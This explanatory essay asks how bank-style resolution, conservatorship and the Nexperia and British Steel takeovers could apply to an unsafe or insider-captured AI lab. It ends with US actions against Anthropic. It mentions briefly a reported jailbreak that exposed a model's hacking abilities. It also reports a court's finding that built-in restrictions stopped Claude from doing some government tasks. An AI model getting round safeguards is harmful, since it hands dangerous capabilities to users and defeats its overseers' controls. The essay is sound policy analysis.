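For a very large banking group, the FDIC prefers a strategy called single point of entry. The agency takes over only the group's parent company, and the subsidiaries that deal with customers stay open. The strategy works only if the parent owes enough long-term debt to absorb the group's losses. A Federal Reserve rule that took effect in 2017 therefore requires such debt from the eight US banking groups that regulators class as globally important.

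Suppose a parent company owns one bank. The bank has $500 billion of assets and owes $420 billion to depositors and other customers and $30 billion to its parent. The parent's only assets are its shares in the bank and that loan, and it owes $50 billion to bondholders. Then the bank loses $40 billion on bad loans.

| $ billion | Before the loss | After the loss | After the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
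| Bank's assets | 500 | 460 | 460 |
| Bank's debts to customers | 420 | 420 | 420 |
| Bank's debt to its parent | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Bank's equity | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Parent's assets | 80 | 40 | 40, now in the bridge company |
| Parent's debt to bondholders | 50 | 50 | 50, left in the receivership |

After the loss, the bank is barely solvent, and its parent owes $10 billion more than it owns. The FDIC takes over the parent and moves the bank's shares and the $30 billion loan to a bridge company. The parent's bondholders and shareholders keep only their claims on the receivership. The bridge company then forgives the loan, which raises the bank's equity from $10 billion to $40 billion. If nothing else goes wrong, and ignoring costs, the bondholders eventually get shares worth $40 billion in exchange for their $50 billion of bonds, and the old shareholders get nothing. The depositors keep all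 their money and may hardly notice the change.

One of Arthur Wilmarth's main complaints in *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise* is that the takeover doesn't change the bank's assets. Cancelling debt improves the accounts but doesn't bring in cash to pay bills. The Treasury fund is empty because the big banks defeated proposals to make them pay into it in advance. The FDIC would therefore have to ask for a very large public loan during a crisis, and Wilmarth thinks it would try hard to avoid that.

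The FDIC's answer on cash is that the eight big groups already keep liquid assets in their main subsidiaries for this purpose, and that a bridge company without the old debts should be able to borrow privately. The Treasury fund would cover temporary cash shortages, not losses. The FDIC could also use the fund to guarantee private loans, which would reduce the public money needed upfront. This deals with the accounting problem better than the political one, because a Treasury Secretary might refuse to lend $100 billion during a fight over the national debt, even if the FDIC has the legal right to borrow it.

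Wilmarth suspects that this happened in March 2023, when regulators chose not to use Title II on Silicon Valley Bank's parent while Congress was arguing over the debt ceiling. That example isn't very strong, because the parent wasn't one of the eight groups that had to issue loss-absorbing debt, and the FDIC thinks an ordinary bank receivership generally suits large regional banks better. His other example, Credit Suisse, is stronger. The Swiss authorities could have written off bonds designed to absorb losses, but they arranged for UBS to take over the bank instead because they feared that wiping out the bondholders would cause a panic in world markets.

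### Living wills

The FDIC would rely on work the banks had done beforehand. Title I of the Dodd-Frank Act requires the largest bank holding companies to write resolution plans, often called living wills. Each plan must show how the company could go through ordinary bankruptcy quickly without seriously harming financial stability. The eight big US banking groups submit plans every two years. Regulators can limit a company's growth or make it sell businesses if it doesn't fix the obstacles they find.

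These plans led banks to reduce their number of legal entities, work out which employees they most needed to keep, and rewrite important service contracts so that suppliers couldn't end them because of a resolution. An AI lab that rents its compute from other companies would benefit a great deal from such contracts, which would be much easier to negotiate while the lab was healthy.

The plans still have weaknesses. Wilmarth notes that regulators found shortcomings in those of four of the five largest US banks. In May 2026, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve approved feedback letters on a later set, the 2025 plans of all eight US groups and 56 foreign-based firms, according to the *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters*.

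Insured banks file a separate set of plans. *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, describes the FDIC's June proposal to remove more than half of the required content. The FDIC would ask for less about strategy and concentrate on operational information it could use when a bank failed. The same priority would make sense for a lab, because on the night of a takeover a receiver would have more use for an accurate list of who can copy the weights than for a long analysis of possible buyers.

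### Is the FDIC ready?

As of December 2026, nobody has used Title II. When Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, presented the 2024 overview, he said that until the agency had successfully resolved one of the eight big groups, "there will be questions as to whether it can be done", according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024). The overview gives far more operational detail than the FDIC had published before, including its preference for a takeover late on a Friday, after US markets close. But FedFin, a consulting firm, titled its report to clients *FDIC Plan to Resolve GSIBs Fails to Answer Many Key Questions* (2024).

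In September 2023, the FDIC's inspector general found that, thirteen years after Congress passed Dodd-Frank, the agency had good high-level procedures for a big bank holding company but hadn't finished the detailed ones that staff would follow. It hadn't written two of the regulations the law required. It needed more planning staff and hadn't fully worked out who would do what in a takeover. It also had no plan for several large companies failing at once, which nearly happened in 2008. The FDIC accepted all 17 of the inspector general's recommendations and planned to finish the work by the end of 2025.

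More relevant to AI, the OIG also found that the FDIC hadn't worked out how to adapt its procedures to other kinds of financial company, such as insurers or the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets. The FDIC already had a legal duty to prepare for these companies, and it knows their industry well. It would be much less prepared for an AI lab.

Some of the doubts come from the FDIC's leadership. In June 2026 Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC and sits on the FDIC's board, told the board that the agency needed to rebuild its ability to carry out resolutions. He said that neither this ability nor its management of the deposit insurance fund was where it needed to be (Gould 2026, *Full Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould*). He was talking about resolutions in general, including those of ordinary banks, which the FDIC has handled for decades.

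### Testing an AI lab against the law

Title II covers bank holding companies, nonbank financial companies supervised by the Federal Reserve, other companies "predominantly engaged" in financial activities, and subsidiaries of any of these that are predominantly financial. Insured banks stay under bank law. A company is predominantly engaged in financial activities only if they bring in at least 85% of its total revenue. A lab with $40 billion of revenue would need to earn at least $34 billion from lending, insurance, investment and similar business. Labs earn most of their money by selling access to models, and they would fall far short of 85% even if they sold a lot of that access to banks.

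Regulators can't get around this by placing a lab under Federal Reserve supervision. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury Secretary, can designate a nonbank company for that supervision if its failure would threaten the financial system, but the company must already be mainly financial. Even in finance, the council has struggled to keep its designations in place. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Reform 10 Years After the Financial Crisis* lists four: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. The council withdrew two after the companies changed, and MetLife had its own overturned in court. A Treasury Secretary who tried to stretch the definition of a financial company to cover a lab would face a similar problem, because whether a company meets that definition is one of the two findings a judge can review. The lab could use its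 income statement to show that it isn't mainly financial.

Title II might still reach some of the companies that finance or supply a lab's computing. A fund that lends to data centres could pass the 85% test, and so might a firm whose main business is leasing chips. If a collapse in AI spending pushed one of these companies towards default and threatened the financial system, the FDIC could become its receiver. The FDIC might then control the lease on a lab's chips but have no authority over the lab.

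Congress could remove the 85% test with a short amendment, and an insolvent lab would then fit the law reasonably well. It would meet the default test, but the Secretary would also have to find that its failure would seriously harm financial stability. That is plausible if the lab owes hundreds of billions of dollars to lenders and cloud companies, but much less so if it raised most of its money by selling shares. The risk that a hostile buyer might get the weights wouldn't count, because that isn't a harm to financial stability.

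The funding rules would also need to change. The first Treasury loan is limited to 10% of the company's assets as recorded in its accounts, and accounting rules generally treat research as an expense. A lab's weights might therefore add little to its recorded assets, however valuable they are, and the loan might not cover the compute bill for long. Large banks and other financial companies would have to cover any shortfall, and they would reasonably question why they should pay for an AI lab.

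An unsafe lab wouldn't qualify even after that amendment, because it can pay its debts. If Congress dropped the default test as well, the receiver would still have to liquidate the lab within five years, not counting any extra time for lawsuits. If the danger comes from the weights, a sale has the same drawback as under bank law, while deleting them destroys much of the value that the receiver is supposed to preserve for creditors and shareholders. If the danger comes from poor security, a competent manager might fix it in a few months. It would then make sense to return the lab to its owners, but the liquidation rule doesn't allow that.

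The rule is even harder to defend for a captured lab, where the shareholders and the proper board are the victims. They need someone to remove the insiders, secure the weights and restore the board's control. A Title II receiver would instead end the board's powers permanently and dissolve the company. Shareholders would probably get some money, since the lab is solvent, but they would lose their company because other people had seized it. Insiders who owned shares would also have a claim on the proceeds.

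Single point of entry would make this worse. It leaves the managers of the operating subsidiaries mostly in place, on the assumption that the trouble can be dealt with at the parent. In a captured lab, those managers may be the people who have locked everyone else out. Title II does not offer conservatorship as an alternative.

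## What happened when governments took control of companies that were not banks?

The one very large test of conservatorship outside banking began in September 2008, when a federal regulator became conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned companies that buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them for investors. The regulator is still running them 18 years later. More recently, Dutch and British authorities took control of the chipmaker Nexperia and of British Steel, while a Chinese company remained the legal owner of each. These cases show what happens when a business has to keep operating for months or years without a buyer, whereas bank failures mostly show how a takeover begins.

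### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

By mid-2008 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed about $5 trillion of mortgages, close to half the US total, and had very little capital to absorb losses. In July Congress passed the Housing and Economic Recovery Act, which created the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) and gave it powers modelled closely on the FDIC's, including a choice between conservatorship and receivership. The legal grounds for using these powers are also similar, and FHFA relied on the simplest, consent. Both boards agreed on 6 September, after officials made clear that they would act even without consent. Like bank law, the act shielded consenting directors from shareholder lawsuits.

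FHFA replaced both chief executives. Henry Paulson, the Treasury Secretary, called the arrangement a "time out" while politicians decided what the companies should become. The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion, a limit it later raised, to cover any gap between the company's debts and its assets. In return, the Treasury got senior preferred shares, which ranked ahead of all other shares and paid a 10% annual dividend on whatever the company had drawn. It also got the right to buy 79.9% of each company's ordinary shares for almost nothing. The existing shares kept trading, but their owners had no say in how the companies were run and received no dividends.

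By 2012 the companies had drawn about $187 billion from the Treasury, so the 10% dividend they owed it came to nearly $19 billion a year. They often earned less than that and borrowed from the Treasury to pay the dividend, which made the next one larger. In August 2012 FHFA and the Treasury replaced the 10% dividend with a "net worth sweep". Each company would pay the Treasury all its net worth above a small reserve every quarter, and the reserve would shrink to zero by 2018. This ended the circular borrowing, because a company with no net worth above the reserve would owe no dividend. But it also meant that the other shareholders could no longer benefit from any recovery.

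The companies recovered almost immediately. In 2013 they paid the Treasury about $130 billion, roughly seven times what they would have owed under the old terms. Much of this came from a one-time accounting gain on tax benefits they had earlier written off. By 2019 they had drawn $191 billion and paid back about $300 billion. Because these payments counted as dividends under the agreement, none of them reduced the original $191 billion claim.

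Shareholders sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Collins v. Yellen* (2021). They argued that a conservator has to conserve a company, and that giving away all its profits does the opposite. The Court unanimously rejected this argument. The 2008 Act allows FHFA to act in the best interests of the company "or the Agency", which the Court took to include the public the agency serves. FHFA could therefore decide that the mortgage market needed a dependable Treasury guarantee more than the companies needed capital. Because FHFA had stayed within its powers, the claim was blocked by a provision that bars courts from acting to "restrain or affect" a conservator, the same wording that protects the FDIC.

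The shareholders also argued that FHFA's structure was unconstitutional because the Act let the President dismiss its single director only for cause. The Court agreed that this violated the separation of powers, and President Biden replaced the director the same day. But the Court refused to cancel the sweep, because the officials who adopted it and carried it out had held office lawfully. It let the shareholders try to prove that the limit on dismissal had itself harmed them, and the lower courts then ruled against them. In a separate case in 2023, a jury awarded shareholders $612 million for breach of an implied promise of good faith, a small sum compared with what the Treasury had collected.

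Together, the two holdings give a conservator wide freedom from the courts and make it answer to the President. Congress could write a law for AI labs that required the conservator to put the lab's own interests first, which would give a judge more to enforce. But after *Collins*, Congress couldn't put a single official in charge and keep that official independent of the White House.

The conservatorship continues, although the sweep has stopped. Since 2019 the Treasury has let the companies keep their profits to rebuild capital. In exchange, the Treasury's claim, which ranks ahead of those of other shareholders, grows with the companies' net worth. It had passed $340 billion by the end of 2024. Ending the conservatorship would require deciding what happens to that claim, and any decision would draw strong objections.

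In June 2026 President Trump said that a share offering for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was still possible (Wolak, 2026, *Trump says Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac IPO still on the table*). But FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, was about to become acting Director of National Intelligence as well, and analysts expected the extra job to delay privatisation further (Martinez, 2026, *Fannie, Freddie shares dip as Pulte's added role raises questions*). By October Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that the administration would deal with ownership "the next year, the year after" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). In November, *How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus, 2026) treated the effort as having failed for now.

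Meanwhile the government has used Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to try to lower mortgage rates. A post by Trump in January 2026 implied that the companies would buy $200 billion of mortgage bonds, which would tend to push rates down. Their holdings had grown by only $57.6 billion by the end of October, according to figures from the housing economist Tom Lawler, published by McBride (2026) in *Lawler*. Still, a conservator that was supposed to be restoring the companies to health was taking part in a campaign for cheaper mortgages. The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman wants the conservatorship to end by the end of 2027. McAlinden (2026), in *Democrats could weaponize Fannie and Freddie in future, says Ackman*, reports his warning that a later administration might misuse its control.

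FHFA's actions can reasonably be defended. Mortgages stayed available through the worst housing crash in generations, the government got back more cash than it put in, and the companies have been profitable in almost every year since 2012. This is good evidence that a conservator can keep a huge company running, but it gives little reason to expect that the conservator's control will be temporary. The 2008 Act sets no deadline and doesn't require FHFA to leave once the companies have recovered, whereas an FDIC bridge bank has at most five years. A government would probably find a frontier model even more useful than a mortgage company, so "until the lab is safe" would be a weak limit unless the law said who decides that, and by when.

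### Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips in enormous numbers, and carmakers depend on them. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, or about $4.5 billion. The United States put Wingtech on an export blacklist in December 2024. On 29 September 2025, a new US rule extended such restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms, which would include Nexperia.

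The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law for keeping essential goods available in an emergency. No minister had used it before. The order let him block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia, its future as a European company or Europe's chip supply, but normal production could continue (Dutch government, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) says the order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities or personnel for a year.

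The Dutch government intervened at Nexperia because of the conduct of its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controlled Wingtech. The government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) cites actions "attributed to the now-suspended CEO" that involved improperly moving product assets, money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity.

While the minister was acting, some of Nexperia's own board members went to the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that can investigate a company and impose temporary measures on it. The chamber made its first orders on 1 October without hearing Wingtech. By 7 October it had suspended Zhang, and it then appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote and transferred all but one of the shares to an administrator. The Dutch government says this was an ordinary company-law procedure in which it played no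 part. Wingtech took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court in November, and Just Auto reports that it objected to the one-day, one-sided procedure and to the state's role.

The court's measures come closer than anything in US bank law to what a captured lab would need. The court took control away from the person accused of misusing it, kept the company intact and left its ownership unchanged. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, a summary of its February 2026 ruling, explains that the shares still belong to Wingtech's subsidiary Yuching Holding, which has only temporarily lost its majority of votes. The court left Yuching in control of one share so that it could attend shareholder meetings and get information.

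China responded on 4 October, when its commerce ministry banned Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting certain products. Nexperia sent silicon wafers, the thin discs that carry the circuits, to a plant in Dongguan that cut them up and packaged them as finished chips. The plant handled about half of Nexperia's output before the crisis, according to Bloomberg's *Nexperia Says Payment Dispute Led to Supply Break With China* (2025). The head of the Chinese business put its share at about 70% of shipments in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). By either figure, the Dutch authorities had taken control of a company that couldn't deliver much of its product without China's permission.

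The company then split. On 26 October the Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying that local managers had failed to pay for them (Malay Mail, 2025). The European side was now without its main packaging plant, which had lost its usual supply of wafers, and carmakers around the world worried about having to stop production.

On 19 November, seven weeks after issuing the order, Karremans suspended it as a gesture of goodwill because China had begun to allow chip exports again. The court's measures stayed in force, but people easily confused them with the order. *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner*, by Calatayud and Kirby, at first implied that Wingtech was back in full control and had to be corrected.

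In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber found valid reasons to doubt that Nexperia had been properly run. It cited a carelessly handled conflict of interest and signs that Zhang, under the threat of sanctions, had changed strategy without consulting colleagues. It ordered a full investigation and kept its measures in place.

China and the Netherlands agreed in July to encourage a settlement (Wang, 2026, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*), but the companies were already in litigation in both countries. In May Wingtech had sued in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). In August the Dongguan court froze about 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and an affiliate. Nexperia (2026) replied that the freeze did not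 affect its operations, because it had not controlled the Chinese companies, a large part of its business, since October 2025. By September the Chinese side had found other sources of wafers, and in November Nexperia claimed $2 billion in damages from Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own Chinese entities (Global Times, 2026, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*).

On 11 November, the Enterprise Chamber went further and told Wingtech, Zhang and others to stop interfering with the business and to respect the powers of the court-appointed officials, according to Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), which draws partly on Wingtech's filings, reports that Wingtech must withdraw two of its claims in the Dongguan court and that most of its obligations carry fines of €5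 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total. Wingtech plans to appeal. It says that no Chinese court can recognise or enforce the ruling, and warns that anyone who helps to breach the Chinese court's own orders may be liable in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

The officials are now looking for investors to take a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says they proposed a "Two Circles" structure that would leave it the Chinese companies and a minority stake in everything else. The officials deny that they are preparing to sell a majority or trying to divide the company, though they say Wingtech and local managers have in effect already divided it. They also argue that handing control back would endanger Nexperia because of export controls in several countries. If so, even an investigation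 that cleared Zhang completely might not end the takeover.

The Dutch authorities seem to have secured the part of Nexperia they could physically reach, but lost most of their influence over the rest by doing so. According to Reuters, the intervention was meant to stop Nexperia's operations from moving to China, but the largest Chinese operation left the group within weeks. The court itself dates the split to after its first measures. The European sites kept working, and Nexperia has been adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. Nobody knows how much Zhang would have moved if the board members had stayed quiet. Wingtech has also done badly, with revenue down 93% in the first nine months of 2026.

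### British Steel

British Steel's plant at Scunthorpe, in the north of England, has the last two working blast furnaces in Britain. Jingye, a Chinese steelmaker, bought the company in 2020. In March 2025, after rejecting a government offer of support, Jingye said the plant was losing £700,000 a day and began consulting on closure. Ministers then concluded that Jingye was no longer buying enough raw material to keep the furnaces running. Unplanned cooling can ruin a blast furnace, so the government had days to act.

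The UK government recalled Parliament from its Easter break on Saturday, 12 April, and the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act became law that evening. The Act lets ministers give directions to a steel company in England if it has stopped using important equipment, or may soon stop, and they think continued use is in the public interest. They can tell the company to order coal, keep staff or run the furnaces. If the company doesn't comply, officials can enter the site, by force if necessary, and do the work themselves. Disobeying a direction is punishable by up to two years in prison.

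Jingye kept its shares and its legal title to the plant but lost the right to shut down the furnaces. Ministers had statutory authority from the first day, unlike President Truman, whose 1952 seizure of American steel mills the Supreme Court struck down. Workers also helped, reportedly keeping Jingye executives out of the Scunthorpe site on the morning of the debate. Within days, officials had secured shipments of coking coal and iron ore, managers from inside the company had temporarily taken over, and British Steel had dropped its plans for redundancies.

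The furnaces kept running, but by early 2026 the government had spent more than £350 million on raw materials, wages and unpaid bills, or well over £1 million a day. It was covering the plant's losses but couldn't easily sell or rebuild it because it didn't own it, and Jingye had little reason to accept a low settlement. In May 2026 the government announced legislation that would let it nationalise the company. Ministers had presented the earlier power as a way to avoid an immediate decision about ownership, and it delayed that decision by about a year.

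### Comparing the takeovers

| | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Nexperia | British Steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Housing and Economic Recovery Act of 2008 | Goods Availability Act of 1952, and separately a company-law inquiry | Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 |
| Trigger | Consent of both boards, with heavy losses on the way | Alleged transfer of assets and technology abroad by the chief executive | Risk that the owner would let the furnaces go out |
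| What the authorities controlled | The whole of both companies | A veto for the minister; votes and top management for the court's appointees | The use of the plant |
| Response | Shareholder lawsuits, mostly unsuccessful | Chinese export ban, a split in the company, lawsuits in two countries | Workers cooperated, and the owner left the government to pay |
| How control ended | It hasn't, after 18 years | Minister's order suspended after seven weeks; court measures still in force | Moving towards nationalisation |

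British ministers and the Dutch court gained control within days of asking for it, and FHFA needed about a weekend, but none of them had a workable plan for giving it back. The obstacles to ending control also had little to do with the reasons for taking it. Fannie and Freddie have been profitable for years, but the Treasury's financial claim on them hinders their release, and at Nexperia officials now cite export controls. To try to avoid these problems, a law for AI labs could require a dated exit plan soon after any takeover. It also should not give the Treasury a financial claim that grows for as long as the takeover lasts.

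### What carries over to an AI lab

The Nexperia case is the most relevant to custody. A US receiver could take control of a lab's headquarters in San Francisco, and the lab's American cloud suppliers would have to obey a federal order. The receiver would have much less influence over a data centre in the Gulf or an office in Asia if the local government objected. Unlike Nexperia, the big US labs don't have a Chinese parent company that can turn to courts in its own country. But Nexperia's managers in Dongguan needed months to find new wafers, while a lab's foreign staff with a copy of the weights would need only enough compute to run them. Without the lab's researchers, their model would gradually go out of date, which might matter commercially but would matter less to someone who wanted to use it for a cyberattack the next month.

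This suggests a different order of events from the Dutch case, where the minister and the court took control first and discovered afterwards how much of the company would obey them. A lab's receiver would want to know beforehand where every copy of the weights is and which governments could protect the people holding it, and would need those governments' agreement before announcing anything. Secrecy prevents a run before a bank closure, and it would also prevent copying before a lab closure, but the plan would be hard to keep secret after asking half a dozen governments for help.

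British Steel is a better guide to the politics of staff and money. The Scunthorpe workers supported the takeover because they would otherwise have lost their jobs, and few of them could have found similar work nearby. A lab's engineers usually have offers from rival labs, and may trust their founders more than the government. A lab would also cost far more to run. Anthropic's compute deals with SpaceX alone could cost about $100 million a day. Customers would cover much of that at a healthy lab, but a government that took over an insolvent one could spend more in a week than Britain spent at Scunthorpe in its first nine months in control.

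British ministers had no safe way to pause while they decided what to do, because a furnace has to keep burning. An AI lab doesn't face the same physical urgency, since it can stop serving a model and start it again later without damaging the weights. Customers would suffer, some badly, but a receiver could switch off the most dangerous services for a few days and restore the rest.

A more serious problem with applying these cases to an unsafe lab is that the authorities wanted each business to carry on much as before, to protect the supply of mortgages, chips and steel. Nobody had to decide whether the product was too dangerous to sell, so even a perfect record would be little evidence of whether officials can judge a frontier model. The closest to a suitable tool is the Dutch minister's veto, which let the state block particular decisions while managers ran the daily work. For a lab, those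 decisions could include releasing a new model or moving weights to another country. A veto would cost much less than a full takeover and be easier to lift. The power to reverse decisions, which can undo the sale of a factory, would be less useful for a lab because a minister can't undo the copying of a file.

Britain had no law for this before the emergency, so Parliament had one Saturday to create powers of forced entry and imprisonment, and the government rejected calls for an expiry date. The US Congress rarely moves that fast. If it did so for an AI lab, it would probably work from a draft supplied by the administration that wanted the power.

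## What can the US government already do to a lab without such a law?

Federal officials have already acted against an AI lab without a resolution law. In 2026 they shut Anthropic out of military contracts, and a separate restriction in June led the company to switch off two of its most capable models for 19 days. Unless a takeover power let officials do something these existing powers don't, it would only give them another power to misuse.

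### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the President could direct private industry for national defense. Its strongest powers are in Title I. Under the priority power, the government can require a company to fill its orders before anyone else's, and agencies use this power regularly, including for software. Under a related power, the government can require a company to accept a contract it would rather refuse. The allocation power is the broadest. It lets the President distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. The government used it to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and has barely used it since.

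What this means for a lab depends on what the government demands, as Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains. (Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a court brief on Anthropic's side.)

| Demand | Legal footing |
|---|---|
| The lab's normal service, ahead of other customers | Well established |
| The same model, without the lab's limits on how customers may use it | Contested, perhaps leaning towards the government |
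| A model retrained to remove its safeguards | Doubtful |

The argument over usage limits is about whether they are part of the product. The government could say that the weights stay the same and only the contract changes. The lab could reply that it sells no model without usage limits, and the regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply.

Retraining is harder to justify because it produces a different model. The government can point to the Act's definition of "services", which includes developing critical technology. But the Supreme Court is sceptical when officials find vast powers in vague wording, and it struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs on those grounds. Rozenshtein also compares retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software for unlocking iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused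 one of those requests, although the FBI was relying on a weaker law than the Act. A lab could also argue that its training choices are a form of speech, so forced retraining would raise a First Amendment problem, but courts haven't settled that question.

Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the government can order a lab to supply something, but the lab's managers stay in charge. The original Act also let the President requisition property, but Congress allowed that title to lapse. A section of the military draft law still lets the President seize a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces. Congress wrote it for factories and mines that produce physical goods, so it fits a lab badly. A President who seized a lab without any statute would face the 1952 Supreme Court ruling against Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

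The Act's information powers may be more useful for planning a resolution. In 2023 President Biden used them to require developers of large models to report on their training runs and safety tests, who held the model weights, and how the weights were protected. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that surveys under these powers had usually been snapshots of an industry, whereas Biden wanted continuous reports. Trump has since revoked the order. The underlying power is the closest existing law comes to a bank examiner's right to see the books, but it depends on Congress keeping the Act alive, and the extension in force when Rozenshtein wrote ran only through September 2026.

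### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

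On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. that Friday to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second implies that it is essential.

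At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The entire rationale for the designation was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated the following Monday. A letter gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal, but the company learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued.

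Michael's main worry was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't access a model after delivering it to the Pentagon, and the government didn't rebut this. Each new version also has to pass tests by the Pentagon and the cloud companies before anyone uses it. On 4 March, two days after the date on the memo, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

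The Pentagon had invoked two procurement laws, and Congress requires challenges under one of them to go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, with opposite results.

In California, Lin blocked the ban with a preliminary order on 26 March. Tillman reported in *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* that the government would appeal. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for criticising them, had given it no proper notice, and had misused a 2010 law aimed at sabotage by an "adversary". The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for telling contractors to drop Anthropic altogether. Lin's order still left agencies free to end their contracts with the company lawfully.

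The judge's injunction covers the Federal Housing Finance Agency, except when it acts as conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The government cited the same bar on court orders that had protected the agency in *Collins*, and Anthropic didn't respond to that argument. If Congress copied that bar into a law for AI labs, it could shield government actions that go well beyond managing the lab.

The Washington court refused in April to suspend the ban during what it called an active military conflict. On 25 September it upheld the ban by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), found good reason to doubt that Claude would perform as the military needed. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into its models had stopped Claude from doing some tasks for government users, and a dispute had arisen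 over its use in an operation overseas. The 2018 law at issue covers manipulation by "any person", not only an adversary, and lets an agency act before giving notice if national security is urgently at stake. The majority thought Anthropic had a fair chance to respond afterwards.

The two courts partly answered different questions. Lin struck down a punishment that reached private companies and agencies with no military work, while the D.C. Circuit decided what the Pentagon may keep out of its own supply chain. The government has a reasonable case on that narrower question. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief on the government's side. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that operational risk can arise whenever a supplier can withhold or alter critical technology, even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. But the courts also disagreed about motive.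 Katsas thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, while Lin thought it wanted to make an example of a critic. Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which called the company "woke" and arrogant, make Lin's reading hard to dismiss.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. In the meantime, the Pentagon can exclude Claude and its contractors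 can't use Claude in their Pentagon work, but other agencies and customers can keep using it. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, described much the same split in April.

### The June export-control order

Export law works much faster. The rules cover software as well as goods, and showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's newest models. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, and it switched both models off for everyone. Checking every user's nationality in that time would have been very difficult.

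The evidence came from Amazon, which had told officials about a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that could reportedly expose Fable's hacking abilities. Amazon took its concern to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because big banks planned to use it. This account comes from unnamed sources, so outsiders can't easily judge how serious the jailbreak was. Amazon also competes with Anthropic. Its warning may still be right, but a bank regulator would normally check a rival's tip against its own examiners' work before closing a bank.

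Anthropic had no hearing before the order took effect. Fortune (2026) reported that it sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the restriction. Access returned on 1 July. Suing would have been difficult because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the general law on court review of agency actions, a law Anthropic had used successfully against the Pentagon. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but a court would be unlikely to decide one in 19 days.

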